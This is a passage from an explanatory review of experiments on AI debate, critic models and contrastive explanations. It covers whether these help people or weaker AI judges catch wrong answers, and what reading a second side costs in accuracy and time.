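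Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for the conditions under which debate helps. Their AI judges could see the whole programming or logic problem and a proposed answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer. In three of five pairs of models, the critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points, with little effect on right ones. It made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critic was hardly better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a dermatologist, too, would gain little from a critic who knows no more than the dermatologist does, or whose objections go unchecked.

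In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 and had GPT-4o argue, with sources, about specific factual claims. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after a single advocate argued one side. That small drop is the average of two large, opposite effects. An advocate for the right answer raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and an advocate for the wrong one lowered it from 61% to 37% (calculated from the paper's figures). Debate's advantage was clear for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) but not for skeptics (4.7 points, p = 0.2).

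*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment on little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In a separate group with a single advocate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

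The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even people who changed their answers at random would have improved. Judging from the percentages, the groups also had only about 92 and 80 people, too few for the nine-point difference in final accuracy to be statistically significant. Combining the debate group with another group that read debates before discussing them gives better evidence. Together, the two groups were right about 61% of the time after reading.

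When AI models judged the same questions, debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Either model alone was far more accurate than the people who had read debates. Someone willing to trust an ordinary model would therefore have done better to ask it for the answer, but debate is meant for cases where that trust isn't justified.

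### Fact-checking with two explanations

A shorter alternative to a full debate is for an AI to write one argument for each answer and show them side by side. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people in five groups. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. ChatGPT, which was right about 78% of the claims, wrote either one explanation with a verdict or a *contrastive* pair, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. Other groups saw passages from Wikipedia. The last column shows sensitivity, calculated roughly from the group averages.

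| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Passages and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |

Showing both sides reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. Sensitivity was almost the same as with one explanation, so the second explanation seems mainly to have made people less willing to follow ChatGPT, much as in Palod and colleagues' experiment with arguments for and against. With 16 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in sensitivity.

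People explained in their comments how they chose. In 42% of cases they compared the strength of the two explanations. In 27% both explanations supported the same conclusion, because ChatGPT could not make a case for the other one. But sometimes it invented facts to make the case. Given the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, ChatGPT repeated that he was third when supporting the claim and correctly stated that he was fifth when refuting it. A reader without a source cannot tell which is right, so the true side is no easier to argue.

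### Answering the user's likely objection

Contrastive explanations can also compare the AI's recommendation with the answer the user would probably have given. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. The 628 participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, aged 62, wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. Most people would choose resistance training, but the AI recommended pilates. It explained that resistance training might build more muscle, but that pilates was better for flexibility.

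To produce such explanations, the researchers trained a user model on choices that other people had made without help. It predicted the most likely choice other than the AI's. For each criterion c, such as intensity or flexibility, the system then calculated

Δ_c = w_c × (fit of the AI's choice − fit of the predicted choice)

where w_c is the weight that an exercise expert gives the criterion. A positive value favors the AI's choice, and a negative one favors the predicted choice. GPT-4 turned the differences into text and left out criteria on which the two exercises were equal. An ordinary explanation covered all the reasons for the AI's choice.

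| Help during the main task | Accuracy with that help | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 56% | 47% |
| Contrast with the user's own first choice | 57% | 43% |

People who saw the contrast with the predicted choice did significantly better afterwards than people who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). Their accuracy during the main task was not significantly different, although the data don't rule out a modest loss. A contrast with a randomly chosen exercise led to 41% accuracy afterwards, so predicting the user's choice may matter, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.09). The later test had only five questions, and it followed immediately, so it is unclear whether the skill lasts. The researchers excluded very low scorers only from the groups with AI help, which makes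 the comparison with the unaided group too favorable to AI help.

These explanations did not reduce overreliance. People followed 58% of the AI's wrong recommendations with either kind of explanation. The contrast had little chance to help in this experiment, because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative shown was wrong too. In practice, the user's likely answer will sometimes be right when the AI's is wrong, and the explanation will then give reasons against the right answer. This is because it still supports only the AI's answer, even though it addresses what the user is likely to think.

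### What the second side costs

For an AI that is usually right, an opponent can do more harm than good. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the second explanation raised accuracy by 21 points when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when ChatGPT was right. If p is the AI's accuracy, showing both sides pays off only when

21 × (1 − p) > 14 × p

which means when p is below 60%. At ChatGPT's actual 78%, one explanation comes out about six points ahead. The same calculation for Rahman and colleagues' experiment puts the limit at about 70%. These limits are rough, because people might trust a more reliable adviser more, and they count both kinds of error equally. A hospital that employs a dermatologist mainly to catch the AI's mistakes might accept some needless doubt about good advice in exchange.

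A critic that must always disagree also creates false balance. If a lesion is plainly a melanoma, the case for "nevus" still gets as much space as the case against it, and a patient could think that doctors really disagree. One remedy is to let the critic agree, as Elasky and colleagues did, though a critic built from the same model may miss the same mistakes. Another is to show the second side only when the AI is unsure, but Bansal and colleagues' adaptive explanations did this without making people more accurate.

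Reading also takes time. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' experiment lasted about 11 minutes, whereas people who saw one explanation in Si and colleagues' experiment needed about one minute per claim. Much of a debate may be unnecessary, since Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique helped AI judges about as much as a critique followed by rebuttals. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which two opposing arguments without rebuttals were the strongest alternative to debate. If people respond the same way, a dermatologist could read a short objection to the AI's diagnosis and then look at the mole again.
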